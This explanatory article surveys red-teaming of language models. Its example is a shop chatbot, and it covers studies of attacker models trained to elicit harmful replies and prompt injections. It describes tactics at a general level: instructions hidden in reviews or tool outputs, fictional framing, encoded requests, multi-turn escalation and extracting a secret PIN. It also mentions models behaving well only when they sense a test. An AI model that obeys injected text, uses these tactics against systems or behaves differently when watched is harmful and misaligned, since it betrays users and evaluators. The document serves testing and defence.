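# Model-based red-teaming alongside benchmarks and human testing of language models

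## The three ways of testing a language model

A language model is a computer program trained on very large amounts of text to produce text in reply to text. Companies build chatbots, writing tools and programming assistants on such models, and they test them before release because even a useful chatbot may insult a customer or reveal someone else's address. Testers have three main methods. A benchmark is a fixed set of test items and a scoring rule that testers apply to many models. In human red-teaming, people write inputs meant to make the model fail. In model-based red-teaming, a second language model writes those inputs, and usually a classifier (a program that sorts text into categories) or a third language model judges the replies.

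*Operationalizing a Threat Model for Red-Teaming Large Language Models (LLMs)* (2024) traces the word "red-teaming" to simulations that the US military ran in the 1960s to anticipate Soviet threats. The glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines *artificial intelligence red-teaming* as "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI ...", which would also cover much ordinary testing. *STAR* (2024), a paper on red-teaming procedure, distinguishes red-teamers from ordinary users by their intent to bring out undesirable behaviour. Jessica Ji warned regulators against using the word for AI testing as a whole, of which red-teaming is one phase, in *What Does AI Red-Teaming Actually Mean*, an article from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET).

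### An example: the shop's chatbot

For example, an online shop might have a customer-service chatbot that can look up a signed-in customer's orders, delivery address and past complaints in the shop's database. The chatbot must never reveal another customer's data. For the tests, the shop fills a copy of the database with invented customers so that a leak harms nobody.

The target is whatever the testers are testing, here the whole chatbot. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a model, the program that turns inputs into outputs, from a system, which joins one or more models to other components such as a chat interface. The distinction matters to the shop because if the database connection returns too many records, a test of the model alone will miss the fault.

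Before writing any tests, the shop needs a threat model that defines who the attacker is, what they can see and change, and what counts as harm. In a survey of red-teaming tools, CSET treats every other design choice as depending on the threat model, because it determines which tests are fair and what a bad result looks like. The shop might start by assuming that the attacker has an ordinary customer account and can type anything into the chat window, but cannot see the shop's private instructions to the model or edit the database. It might define harm as any reply that contains a detail from another customer's record.

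Testers who want numbers from the exercise have to define the threat more exactly. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, build a threat model from success criteria, a distribution over the goals an attacker might have, and the conditions under which the attacker works. The shop has a success criterion (a leak) and conditions (an account and a chat window), but it has not yet specified the attacker's goals. These matter because a chatbot may protect one named person's address but leak a list of everyone who bought a certain product, or the reverse.

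Now suppose that the chatbot also reads product reviews, and that the attacker can post one containing instructions to the chatbot. Security researchers call this prompt injection, which is text that tries to make a model follow instructions from a source it should not obey. OWASP, a software security foundation, uses the term more broadly. Its *LLM01:2025 Prompt Injection* covers both direct injections, which arrive in the user's own message, and indirect ones, which arrive through outside material such as the review. It also counts jailbreaking, which means getting a model to disregard its safety rules, as a form of injection. Tests that cover only the chat window don't check whether the chatbot follows instructions in reviews.

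The judge decides whether a reply counts as a failure. It can be a program, a classifier, a language model or a person. The shop could write a program that searches every reply for the invented names and addresses. This takes little compute and gives consistent results, but it would miss a leak that describes a house without giving its number (a false negative). A language model might catch that leak but might also flag a harmless reply in which the chatbot reads a customer's own address back to them (a false positive). Chouldechova and colleagues distinguish the judge from the standard it approximates, which might be an expert's ruling on whether the reply broke the shop's policy. Testers seldom have that ruling for every reply, so they rely on the judge, and its mistakes affect their results.

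### The three methods applied to the chatbot

For a benchmark, the shop writes 500 messages, some plain requests for another customer's order and some with an excuse attached. It fixes the scoring rule and runs the set on the current chatbot, next month's version and a competitor's product. Because the messages stay the same, the shop can compare the scores, allowing for some randomness in the models' replies. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a notice on draft guidance, describes such tests as particularly useful to organisations short of time, expertise or resources, but adds that they cannot meet every objective of an evaluation.

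Benchmarks can become less useful over time, however. If the 500 messages end up in the next model's training data, that model's score can rise without any improvement on other messages. A benchmark can also reach saturation, when the best models score so high that evaluators can no longer use it to tell them apart. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* (2026), guidance from a body of nine countries and the European Union, advises evaluators to check for both problems before they adopt a public benchmark. It also mentions automatic scans of transcripts for evaluation awareness, a model's recognition, stated or inferred, that it is being tested. If a chatbot behaves well only when a message looks like a test, its score would overstate how well it behaves with customers.

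For human red-teaming, the shop hires a few people for a week and tells them what the chatbot must not do. One of them notices that the chatbot will confirm whether a given email address belongs to an account. Nobody had listed that as a leak, so she investigates it and the shop adds it to its threat model. *Challenges in red teaming AI systems* (2024), a post by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, describes several kinds of human tester: specialists in a subject such as child safety, paid crowdworkers, and members of the public at events like a 2023 challenge with thousands of participants. For *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022), Anthropic asked crowdworkers to use their own judgement about what to attack, and it published the 38,961 resulting attacks.

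In model-based red-teaming, the shop gives an attacker model a description of the chatbot and a goal, such as obtaining the address of one invented customer. The attacker model writes a message, the chatbot replies, and the judge marks the reply. In the simplest arrangement, the attacker model writes thousands of messages without receiving any of the replies. In an adaptive arrangement, it receives each reply, perhaps with the judge's verdict, and uses it to write the next message, until it succeeds or exhausts its query budget. The query budget is the number of times an attacker may try the target before the testers count the result. Human attackers have query budgets too, usually measured in working hours.

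Testers can also train the attacker model, often by reinforcement learning. In this method, a scoring procedure gives each of the model's outputs a number called a reward, and training makes highly rewarded outputs more likely. Here the outputs are test messages, and the reward comes from the judge's verdict on the chatbot's reply, so over many rounds the attacker model writes more messages that cause leaks. If the testers train the chatbot against the attacker at the same time, so that both improve, the method is called self-play.

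Ten thousand messages may all be rewordings of one trick, so testers look at diversity and coverage. Diversity is how much the tests in a set differ from one another, and coverage is how much of the range of possible failures the set reaches. Diversity is easier to measure because a program can compare the messages with each other. Measuring coverage would require a complete list of the ways the chatbot can fail, and the shop needs red-teaming largely because it doesn't have that list.

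| | Benchmark | Human red-teaming | Model-based red-teaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes the tests | Researchers or testers, in advance | People, as they go along | An attacker model |
| Who judges | Usually a program or a language model, by a fixed rule | Usually people, sometimes with a classifier's help | Usually a classifier or a language model, ideally with people checking a sample |
| Whether the tests change with the target | No | Yes: testers read the replies and adjust | Yes, if the attacker model receives replies or trains on verdicts; otherwise no |
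| Question the method answers | How does this target compare with others, or with its own last version, on these items? | What can go wrong that nobody has listed? | How many failures of a described kind turn up when attempts are cheap? |

In practice, the methods in the columns overlap. Once the shop saves its testers' best messages and reruns them every month, it has turned human red-teaming into a benchmark. Anthropic describes a similar process, in which experts probe a model by hand, settle on inputs that work, and then have a language model write hundreds or thousands of variations.

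### Automated and model-based red-teaming

"Automated red-teaming" is a wider term than "model-based red-teaming". It covers any method in which software produces the attacks, whether or not a language model writes them. Examples include a script that works through a stored list of attacks, a template with blanks for names and products, and numerical search, in which a program alters an input piece by piece and keeps the changes that push the target towards a bad reply. Among the tools that CSET surveyed, NVIDIA's Garak runs a fixed set of prompts, which is automated but not model-based. The Python Risk Identification Tool can use other AI systems to attack the target, which is model-based testing.

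Numerical search often produces strings of characters that no customer would type. In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022) instead wanted well-formed sentences, because these represent failures that users might encounter. They also wanted to control the subject. Testers can switch an attacker model from delivery addresses to refunds by changing its written instruction, which usually takes a few minutes.

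The term "automated" is used loosely in the field, so a reader has to check which part of a test is automatic. Anthropic uses "automated red teaming" to mean attacks by models. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science calls an evaluation automated when no person scores the individual answers, regardless of who wrote the questions, and its guidance on such evaluations doesn't cover red-teaming.

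### Finding a failure and estimating how often it occurs

One leak that the shop can reproduce proves that the chatbot can leak. That may be enough for the engineer who has to repair the fault, but the shop's managers will probably want to know how often it happens, which is harder to establish. Chouldechova and colleagues observe that people traditionally used red-teaming to show that a failure can happen, and increasingly use it to estimate how often it does.

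The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of attempts, or of scenarios, in which the judge records a failure. The choice of unit can change the figure greatly. Suppose the shop sets 50 scenarios, each with its own goal, and allows 20 attempts at each. If the judge records 10 leaks in the 1,000 attempts, spread over 9 scenarios, the attack success rate is 1% by attempt and 18% by scenario. The query budget matters just as much. If every attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. With *p* at 1%, that chance is 18% for 20 attempts and 63% for 100. An attack success rate therefore means little unless it is reported with its unit and query budget.

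The 1% and 18% figures also don't estimate the share of customers who will see a leak, because the attacker chose messages that might work, while most customers only want their parcel. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) calls red-teaming "adversarial rather than population-representative" for this reason. A benchmark can better estimate how often a model fails in everyday use if its items resemble what customers write, but many safety benchmarks consist of requests that few customers would make.

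A test that finds no leaks is better evidence against frequent leaks than against rare ones. If the chatbot leaked in 1% of conversations like those in the test, 300 independent trials would all come out clean only about 5% of the time, so a clean result is fair evidence that the rate is lower. If it leaked once in 100,000 conversations, 300 trials would come out clean 99.7% of the time, so the shop would learn almost nothing from a clean result about whether such rare leaks occur. At that rate, a shop with 100,000 conversations a month would expect about one leak a month. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) calculates a threshold rate of harm, assuming a fixed scoring rule and roughly independent trials. Above that threshold, a clean result on a benchmark of modest size is stronger evidence than a single reproduced failure. No benchmark of feasible size can provide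 the specified evidence of safety for rates below it, and lowering the threshold tenfold takes ten times as many tests.

Kaur extends the argument to adaptive and automated attackers. The strength of their evidence also depends on how much the test results would differ between a safe target and an unsafe one. Even with a high success rate, an attacker model that broke safe and unsafe chatbots equally often would not help the shop tell them apart.

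### Why researchers added model-written tests

By the early 2020s, researchers were already writing adversarial tests by hand. Some wrote the test messages one at a time. Others wrote templates and code to fill them, or collected human examples and trained a model to produce more like them, which in one project required about 50,000 examples. Perez and colleagues, most of them at the AI company DeepMind, objected that these methods all relied on human effort and creativity, and that the expense of human writers limited the number and diversity of failures found.

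Perez and colleagues used Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter in 2016, as an example of what testing before release can miss. Hostile users got it to produce racist and sexual messages, which went out to more than 50,000 followers, and Microsoft withdrew it within 16 hours. The company said afterwards that it had prepared for many kinds of abuse but had made "a critical oversight" about this one. In their summary for DeepMind's website, Perez and colleagues wrote that so many inputs can lead a model to produce harmful text that testers struggle to find all the failures before release. They called paid human testing "effective but expensive".

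Perez and colleagues proposed having one language model (the attacker) write the test questions, a second answer them, and a classifier pick out the harmful answers, so that people could concentrate on those. They wanted this to "complement manual testing" rather than replace it, because the method has limits. An attacker model has biases from its training data, so it will write about some topics and groups of people far more than others. A flawed classifier may raise so many false alarms that people or other classifiers have to check its findings, and it may miss whole kinds of failure. They also wrote that even a run with no failures is evidence of low risk only on the distribution of cases the attacker produced.

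## Experiments in which one language model writes tests for another

Perez and colleagues tested their proposal in 2022 on a chatbot built from Gopher, a DeepMind language model with 280 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). They made the chatbot by placing a hand-written passage before every conversation to set its tone. Developers now also train their chatbots to refuse harmful requests, so the failure rates from 2022 are out of date. In those first experiments, the attacking models that succeeded most often repeatedly generated nearly the same question. Later researchers kept the basic procedure and worked on this weakness.

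### Generate, reply, judge

In each test, the attacker model generates a question *x*, the target generates a reply *y*, and the judge gives the pair a score *r*(*x*, *y*), its estimate of the probability that the reply is offensive. Perez and colleagues counted a score of 0.5 or more as a failure.

Gopher was also the attacker, with a different written instruction. The judge was a version of Gopher with only 1.4 billion parameters, trained on conversations in which people tried to provoke chatbots. It took the earlier conversation into account. Classifiers that didn't have this context did poorly, which is unsurprising, since "yes" is offensive after some questions and harmless after others.

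The procedure needs only the target's replies and a score for each, so testers don't need access to the target's inner workings. They can replace the judge with a few lines of code that search each reply for a social security number. Choosing how the attacker should generate its questions is harder, and Perez and colleagues compared four methods.

### Four ways to generate the questions

In zero-shot generation, the attacker works without examples. Perez and colleagues gave Gopher the opening of a numbered list of questions to ask someone, and Gopher wrote the next item. They sampled until they had 500,000 different questions, many of them small talk about work, family, romance and hobbies. The chatbot replied offensively to 18,444 of them (3.7%), although the prompt hadn't asked for provocative questions.

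The other three methods used these results to raise the rate. In stochastic few-shot generation, the instruction also listed five questions from the zero-shot set, and the attacker continued the list with similar ones. The program picked the five at random but was more likely to pick questions that had already worked. The probability of picking a question was proportional to exp(*r*/*T*), where *r* is the judge's score for the chatbot's reply and *T*, the temperature, controls how much a high score raises the probability.

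Perez and colleagues set *T* to 1/10, which gives a question scored 0.9 a weight of e^9, about 8,100, and a question scored 0.1 a weight of e^1, about 2.7. The program is therefore about 3,000 times as likely to pick the first. The preference has to be strong because failures are rare. Suppose, for simplicity, that 3.7% of the questions scored 0.9 and all the others 0.1. About 99% of the picks would then be questions that had caused an offensive reply, compared with only about 8% if *T* were 1.

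For supervised learning, the team trained the attacker further on the zero-shot questions that had caused failures, to make it more likely to generate similar ones. They made only one pass through this data to keep the questions varied and avoid overfitting.

Reinforcement learning started from the supervised attacker and aimed to maximise E[*r*(*x*, *y*)], the judge's average score over the questions that the attacker generates. The reward for each question was −log(1 − *r*), which rises steeply as *r* approaches 1, so raising the score from 0.9 to 0.99 adds about as much reward as raising it from 0.1 to 0.9. Text without a question mark received a reward of −3.

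Taken alone, this objective has a useless solution. An average over the attacker's questions is highest when the attacker asks its single best question every time. Perez and colleagues therefore added a penalty, and trained the attacker to minimise

(1 − α) × *L* + α × KL(*p*, *p*₀).

Here *L* is the reinforcement-learning loss, which falls as the reward rises. The trained attacker assigns probabilities *p* to each possible next piece of text, and *p*₀ are the probabilities it assigned before reinforcement learning. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far *p* has moved from *p*₀ and is zero when they are identical. The starting model spread its probability over many questions, so an attacker that puts nearly all its probability on one question receives a large penalty. The weight α, between 0 and 1, sets how much the penalty counts.

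The team measured the diversity of the questions in several ways, including Self-BLEU and the percentage of three-word sequences that are unique. Self-BLEU measures how many word sequences each question shares with the most similar question in a sample of 1,000, so a lower score means more variety.

| Method | Offensive replies | Self-BLEU | Unique three-word sequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 3.7% | 42.3 | 70.5% |
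| Stochastic few-shot, *T* = 1/10 | 7.7% | 44.3 | 66.8% |
| Supervised learning | 8.7% | 49.8 | 61.6% |
| Reinforcement learning, α = 0.40 | 13.9% | 51.8 | 60.5% |
| Reinforcement learning, α = 0.35 | 27.7% | 79.3 | 33.3% |
| Reinforcement learning, α = 0.30 | 42.3% | 84.4 | 23.3% |

### The trade-off between success and diversity

With the weakest penalty, the attacker got an offensive reply to more than 40% of its questions, but 78% of those questions contained the word "invisible". The chatbot tended to answer badly when asked what it would do if nobody could see it, and the attacker learned during training to ask variations of that question.

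Counting these failures overstates how much a developer would learn from them. In 1,000 questions, the reinforcement-learning attacker would cause about 420 offensive replies and the zero-shot attacker about 37. Most of the 420 could come from a single weakness, which the developer might remove with one repair, while the 37 would be spread over more subjects. Perez and colleagues thought both kinds of attacker were useful. Varied questions help with coverage, and difficult ones are a better model of a hostile user, who will repeat whatever works.

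Eliciting more offensive replies doesn't always make the questions less diverse. When the team used a much smaller attacker, a 7-billion-parameter Gopher, and lowered the few-shot temperature from 1 to 0.001, offensive replies rose from 5.4% to 13.4%, while diversity, measured by Self-BLEU, hardly changed. However, the share of questions that the judge rated offensive also rose, from 6.8% to 36.1%, so part of the gain came from provoking the chatbot more openly.

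The number and variety of failures also helped the team find their causes. They sorted the failing zero-shot questions into 100 groups by wording and saw that the chatbot often went along with a question's unethical premise. They ranked phrases in the chatbot's replies by how often replies containing them were offensive, which led them to a joke about dyslexic people that occurs 546 times in Gopher's training data. A developer can delete such a joke before training the next model. Perez and colleagues also compared their questions with a human-written collection and concluded that the two complement each other.

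By changing the attacker's instruction and the judge, the team could look for other harms:

- **Copied training data.** A program looked for any 13 consecutive words that also occur in Gopher's training data. It found them in 1,709 replies to the 500,000 zero-shot questions. In 821 of these, the passage occurred only once in the training data, so a text doesn't have to be common for a model to repeat it.
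- **Contact details.** After 100,000 questions asking for a phone number, 3,206 replies contained one. Some were the numbers of real helplines or private people, which the chatbot gave as its own. The same test for home addresses turned up one reply, with an address that was apparently invented.
- **Bias against groups.** The attacker generated the names of 10,000 groups of people as well as questions about them. The rate of offensive replies varied greatly between groups, but some of the names were useless, such as "Gnomes", and the team recommended the method only for finding candidates that people then review.
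- **Whole conversations.** The attacker and the chatbot took up to eight turns each. With adversarial instructions, offensive replies generally became more common as the conversation went on, and one offensive reply made another more likely.

### Separate goals and a reward for variety

Beutel, Xiao and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) dealt with the trade-off in *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning* by dividing the attacker's work into two stages. They first collected a varied list of goals, then trained an attacker to achieve whichever goal it received. The goals only have to differ from one another, not work as attacks, and a language model can easily produce hundreds of them, each with a criterion for success. The team also used a language model to extract goals and criteria from a published collection of human-written attacks.

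The criterion determined the reward for that goal alone. A language model received the target's reply and a yes-or-no question based on the criterion, and the reward was the probability it gave to "yes". For the shop's chatbot, one goal might be to get a certain customer's address and another to get a list of everyone who bought a certain product. Each goal would have its own question, so an attacker that repeats one trick would get little reward on goals where the trick doesn't work.

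Beutel and colleagues found that the attacks could still resemble each other in style, with the same framing around different requests. They therefore had the attacker write a series of attacks for each goal. They gave every attack after the first a diversity reward of 1 − *s*, where *s* is its similarity to the most similar earlier attack in the series. They calculated similarity from embeddings, which are lists of numbers that are similar for texts with similar content. In one version they first removed the part of each embedding that reflected the goals, so that the reward depended on style and tactics.

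The full reward was the product of four factors: success, similarity to a varied set of example attacks (for the first attack in a sequence), diversity (for the later ones) and length. The team included length because an attacker can make its attacks look different by padding them with arbitrary text. They multiplied the factors so that a high value on one could not make up for a very low value on another.

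The target was OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo, and the attackers were about the size of GPT-3.5. The attackers had no safety training because a safety-trained model may refuse to write attacks. The table shows results for attacks meant to make the target produce unsafe content. The attack success rate is the share of single attacks whose replies OpenAI's moderation classifier marked as unsafe. It is averaged over ten attacks for each of 654 test goals and, for the trained attackers, over three training runs. Higher diversity figures mean more variety.

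| Attacker | Attack success rate | Diversity | Diversity of style |
|---|---|---|---|
| One example in the instruction, no reinforcement learning | 1% | 0.24 | 0.67 |
| Reward from the moderation classifier only, as in 2022 | 96% | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| Added penalty for resembling earlier attacks ("curiosity") | 69% | 0.08 | 0.21 |
| Goals with their own rewards | 89% | 0.11 | 0.31 |
| The same, with several attacks in a row | 86% | 0.15 | 0.38 |
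| The same, with diversity measured on style | 79% | 0.14 | 0.48 |

The method from 2022 again produced very successful and nearly identical attacks. Beutel and colleagues raised style diversity from 0.05 to 0.48, but the success rate fell by 17 percentage points. That is a much better trade-off than the choice between 1% and 96%, though among the team's own three versions, every gain in style diversity still lowered the success rate. Results also varied a good deal between training runs, by 42 percentage points either way for the curiosity method.

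The separate goals worked less well than the table suggests. The attacks were more varied than before, but when the team checked whether each one had achieved its own goal, and not just produced something unsafe, the success rate was 15% for the attacker that wrote one attack per goal and 3% for the attackers that wrote several. Half of the success reward came from the moderation classifier, and training mostly raised that half.

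A second experiment, on indirect prompt injection, avoided this problem. No general classifier can judge these attacks, because a reply that is wrong for one user's request may be right for another's, so the success reward was based entirely on each goal's criterion. Beutel and colleagues trained the attackers on injections in web pages and tested them on 1,102 new goals with injections in the output of software tools. The success rate rose from 2% without reinforcement learning to between 32% and 42% with it. Overall diversity fell only slightly, from 0.23 to about 0.20, but diversity of style dropped from 0.78 to at most 0.62.

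### Goals outside the training set

If an attacker model needs new training for each kind of harm, testers can't use it on a new harm until they have retrained it. In *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model*, Padmakumar, Derczynski and colleagues (2026) at NVIDIA tried to train an attacker that can work from a written description of a goal it has never trained on. They took the descriptions of their goals from Garak, NVIDIA's testing tool, but did not use its stored prompts. Many of the goals concern programming, such as getting a model to write malware, and fall outside what content-safety classifiers detect.

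For each goal, a large language model wrote examples, ways of disguising the request, and a list of criteria for judging replies. The attacker was Qwen3-8B, a small model from the Chinese company Alibaba. It received a goal with an example and a disguise, wrote an attack, and scored 1 if a judge model found that the target's reply met the criteria, 0 if the attack failed, and −0.2 if its output was badly formatted. Qwen3-8B could still learn the task despite its safety training, which Beutel and colleagues had avoided in their attackers.

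Padmakumar and colleagues tested the attacks on Qwen3-8B itself and on Gemma-3-12b-it, a Google model. On goals from the training set, the trained attacker succeeded 85% of the time, against 33.89% for the same model before training. On new goals, the rates were 29.35% after training and 20.87% before. The team judged the attacks on new goals with Garak's detectors, which are mostly fixed programs. The detectors had played no part in training, so the attacker couldn't have learned to exploit them, but they can miss a harmful reply in an unexpected form or count an unrecognised refusal as a success.

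Training the attacker helped with new goals, but far less than with familiar ones. Another version of the attacker reached a 37.8% success rate on the new goals, but the team had chosen its main version by results on the training goals, as testers would have to do when facing an unknown harm. On some new goals the success rate was zero both before and after training, because the model that wrote the examples had changed the goal so much that the attacks targeted something the detector didn't check for.

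In this experiment, successful attacks from the untrained model were slightly more varied on average than those from the best trained attackers. Among the trained attackers, however, the more successful ones also wrote more varied attacks, the reverse of what Perez and colleagues saw when they weakened the penalty. The detailed instructions may explain this, since each already contained a different example and disguise. Adding a reward for diversity sometimes improved both success and variety, but sometimes made training collapse and left a very poor attacker.

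### Attacks spread over a conversation

Testers can also give the attacker better instructions instead of training it, so that no reward pushes it towards a single question. Pavlova, Brinkman and colleagues (2024) took this approach at Meta in *Automated Red Teaming with GOAT* (Generative Offensive Agent Tester). They noted that most automated methods looked for one perfect message, while ordinary users rephrase, insist and change their approach over several turns.

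GOAT's attacker is a general-purpose model that its developers had trained to be helpful even when a request was unsafe. Its instructions describe seven kinds of attack that people had already discovered. Some specify how the reply should begin, some mix a harmful request with harmless ones, and some put the request in a fictional setting. At each turn the attacker writes an observation about the target's last reply, a thought about progress towards the goal, a strategy, and the next message, which is the only part the target receives. Testers can add a new kind of attack by describing it in plain language.

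Pavlova and colleagues gave GOAT the 100 harmful requests in JailbreakBench, a public benchmark, and allowed at most five turns per conversation. The open model Llama 3.0 70B judged every reply. They reported ASR@10, the share of requests that led to an unsafe reply in at least one of ten conversations. In the 2024 version of the paper, ASR@10 was 97% for Meta's own Llama 3.1 8B and 88% for GPT-4 Turbo. The 2025 conference version of *Automated Red Teaming with GOAT* gives 96% for Llama 3.1 8B, 91% for the larger Llama 3.1 70B and 94% for OpenAI's GPT-4o.

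These numbers depend heavily on the query budget, which was up to 50 messages per request. If all requests were equally hard and the conversations independent, a success rate of about 28% per conversation would give 96% over ten conversations. The numbers are therefore not comparable with the GPT-4 Turbo rates in the table above, which count single attacks.

In the 2024 tests, GOAT did better than Crescendo on every target. Crescendo is an earlier automated method that starts with a harmless conversation and escalates gradually. Pavlova and colleagues gave both methods the same attacker model and limited both to five turns, because the target with the shortest context window could not hold a longer conversation. The limit probably put Crescendo at a disadvantage, since it needed more turns to reach its best results.

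GOAT's variety comes from a list of attacks that people wrote. In successful conversations with Llama 3.1 8B, the attacker overwhelmingly opened with a hypothetical setting, then used the other kinds of attack more evenly by the last turn. GOAT's developers wanted it to cover known risks on a large scale so that human testers could explore new ones. This division of work is sensible for a system that recombines known methods, but it leaves open whether software could also devise the methods.

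### Searching over attack programs

Every method described so far relies on a program, written by researchers, that decides how to produce attacks, which kinds to combine and where to send them. In *AutoRISE*, Gautam, Bahramali and Atluri (2026), all at Microsoft, have Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, rewrite such a program, starting from a version that contains nine known kinds of attack. In each cycle, the agent reads the results of the last one, notes a possible explanation for them, and edits the program. The new version runs for five minutes. If it scores higher than the last one, the agent keeps the edit. Otherwise, it restores the old program.

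The score is a weighted sum:

*S* = 0.60 × success + 0.10 × diversity + 0.10 × novelty + 0.10 × categories + 0.10 × targets.

Success is the share of attempts that the judges mark as harmful. Diversity is the average difference between the attacks' embeddings, and novelty is the share of attacks that don't closely resemble any from the last three cycles. The last two terms are the share of eight harm categories with at least three successes and the share of targets with at least one. Because the terms are added, a high success rate can offset low diversity. Beutel and colleagues multiplied their terms to prevent this. An edit that reduced diversity from its maximum to zero would still increase the total score if it raised the success rate by more than 17 percentage points.

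The judges were three models from different companies, GPT-5.2, Grok-3 and DeepSeek-V3.2, and at least two had to agree for a result to count as a success. Their majority verdict matched human labels about 90% of the time on average, across three sets totalling 1,100 replies.

To find out whether rewriting the program mattered, Gautam and colleagues ran three versions of the agent for 30 cycles each against GPT-4.1. The first could change only numbers, such as how often to use each kind of attack. The second could also add written templates, and the third could change anything in the program. Over the final 13 cycles, their success rates averaged 46%, 64% and 79%, in that order. Each template the second agent added produced fresh-looking attacks for only a cycle or two, and diversity levelled off at about 0.40 however many it added. The third agent wrote code that combined kinds of attack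 and chose among them by category of harm. Its best cycle reached 85%, against 83% for the second agent, so its advantage was mainly in sustaining a high rate. The comparison covers only one target model.

The team then ran the unrestricted agent twice more and made a set of 200 attacks from each run. They developed the standard set against four models with moderate defences, including GPT-4o and Grok 3, and the frontier set against two with stronger defences, GPT-5.4 and o4-mini. On five models not used in development, the standard set succeeded 40.0% of the time on average, against 23.0% for the best of eight existing sets. Its success rate ranged from 88% on GPT-4.1-mini to 3% on GPT-5.2. The frontier set succeeded 12.2% of the time on GPT-5.4, where no existing set exceeded 1.4%, and 26.8% on o4-mini, where the best existing set reached 11.0%. Some of the gain over the existing sets arises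 because Gautam and colleagues kept only attacks that had already worked on at least one model.

Although the score included diversity and novelty, three of the original nine kinds of attack produced 90% of the successes in the standard run. Against the stronger models, the original kinds succeeded only 1% to 2% of the time. The agent then built two more, one that encodes the request and one that fills the message with examples, and these produced 97% of the successes in the frontier run. The wording varies much more than it did in the 2022 experiments, but the search still settles on the few methods that work.

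All of these experiments kept the target fixed while the attacker changed, unlike the work on GPT-Red, in which developers trained an attacker against defending models.

### From the attacker's questions to users' messages

Failures have become very cheap to find. The two main AutoRISE runs cost $116 in model usage fees and took about 15 hours. The standard run found 579 successful attacks at about 7 cents each, and the frontier run found 258 at about 29 cents each. More than half of the money went to the judges. Perez and colleagues had already found that an attacker with 7 billion parameters worked about as well as one with 280 billion in the tests that compared them.

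If the judge was right, a failure found this way did happen, but it may not happen again on the next attempt. When Gautam and colleagues sent their frontier attacks again, attacks that had worked before worked only about 29% of the time on GPT-5.4 and about 43% of the time on o4-mini. But the overall success rates varied by less than two percentage points between repeated runs.

As with the shop's chatbot, even a stable success rate doesn't measure how often users will meet the failure. If *f*(*x*) is the probability that the target fails on message *x*, the experiment estimates the average of *f*(*x*) over the attacker's messages, while the developer needs the average over the users' messages. The two averages can differ widely. By changing only the attacker, Perez and colleagues measured rates from 3.7% to 42.3% on one chatbot, and Beutel and colleagues measured rates from 1% to 96% on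 GPT-4 Turbo.

To convert the failure rate on the attacker's messages into the rate on users' messages, testers would have to weight each message by how much more or less often users write it than the attacker does. Before release, they seldom have the usage records this requires. The correction could raise or lower the estimate. If the chatbot fails on half of all questions about invisibility, but only one user message in 100,000 is such a question, this weakness accounts for one offensive reply in 200,000 messages, even if it appears often in the test results. A failure that turned up only a few times among 500,000 generated questions may concern something that users ask about every day. Perez and colleagues therefore advised testers to examine small groups of failures as carefully as large ones.

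## An attacker trained against defending models

A developer who has collected thousands of successful attacks can train the target model to resist them. If the collection is fixed, however, the target may learn to resist only those attacks and close copies of them, and stay vulnerable to others. OpenAI therefore used self-play to train an attacker, GPT-Red, against a group of defending models. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest published experiment of this kind, which used about as much computation as the reinforcement learning for OpenAI's recent GPT-5 models.

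GPT-Red mainly writes direct and indirect prompt injections. OpenAI teaches its models an instruction hierarchy, which ranks sources of instructions by priority. For example, a shop's private instructions outrank a customer's message, which outranks a product review. An injection succeeds when the model breaks this order.

### What GPT-Red can see and change

For indirect injections, GPT-Red can alter a single tool response, the text that a tool such as a web search or an email program returns to the defender. It can instead add or edit a few unprivileged files, such as a downloaded market report, but it can't change the file that holds the user's standing instructions. In the shop's case, it could rewrite one review but not the program that fetches reviews.

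GPT-Red usually receives the user's latest message and the original text that its attack will replace. It can also try attacks on the defender a limited number of times. After a try, it sometimes gets a full record of what the defender did, and often the probabilities that the defender assigned to each piece of text. Wallace and colleagues call this threat model realistic. It is realistic about where GPT-Red can put its attacks, but a stranger who posts a review can't see the chatbot's probabilities. A developer looking for weaknesses has good reason to give the attacker this extra information, though the success rates will tend to exceed what a stranger could achieve.

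To try an attack, GPT-Red saves it in a file and sends the file to a query tool. The tool inserts the text in the agreed place, runs the defender, and returns the results with feedback from judge models. GPT-Red can then edit the file and try again, or write a short program that tests many versions at once. In one case, it worked out a defender's secret PIN by repeatedly narrowing down the possible numbers.

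Wallace and colleagues tested this arrangement separately, using an attacker with no special training in attacks. In one condition, the attacker wrote a set of independent attacks. In the other, it made the same number of queries one after another and could see the earlier results. They counted a scenario as a success if at least one attack worked. More queries helped in both conditions, but the sequential attacker succeeded in more scenarios with the same number of queries, especially when that number was large.

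### The training loop

Both sides start as models that can already reason well. Each round of self-play then has seven steps:

1. The training program picks a task, such as answering a question from a web search, and one of the defending models.
2. It picks the place where the attack will go and gives the attacker a goal, such as making the defender send private data to an outside address.
3. The attacker tries out attacks on the defender until it is satisfied or runs out of time, and then submits one. The program discards the trial runs.
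4. Other programs and language models check that the attack is valid. An invalid attack earns zero reward.
5. The program inserts the final attack and lets the defender continue from that point.
6. The program rewards the attacker if the attack achieved its goal, and the defender if it resisted the attack and finished its original task.
7. Reinforcement learning updates both models.

Only the run in step 5 counts, so an attack that worked once by luck during the trials may earn nothing. This favours attacks that work reliably.

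The validity check in step 4 stops the attacker from earning rewards in ways that no real attacker could use. An attack may have to match the format of the tool response it replaces, or stay under a length limit. If the attacker replaces an image, the new one must keep the facts the user needs, since otherwise the attacker could make the task impossible. When the goal is to get harmful content, the check also rejects requests that already contain the harmful material and only ask for a translation, because the answer would give the user no new information.

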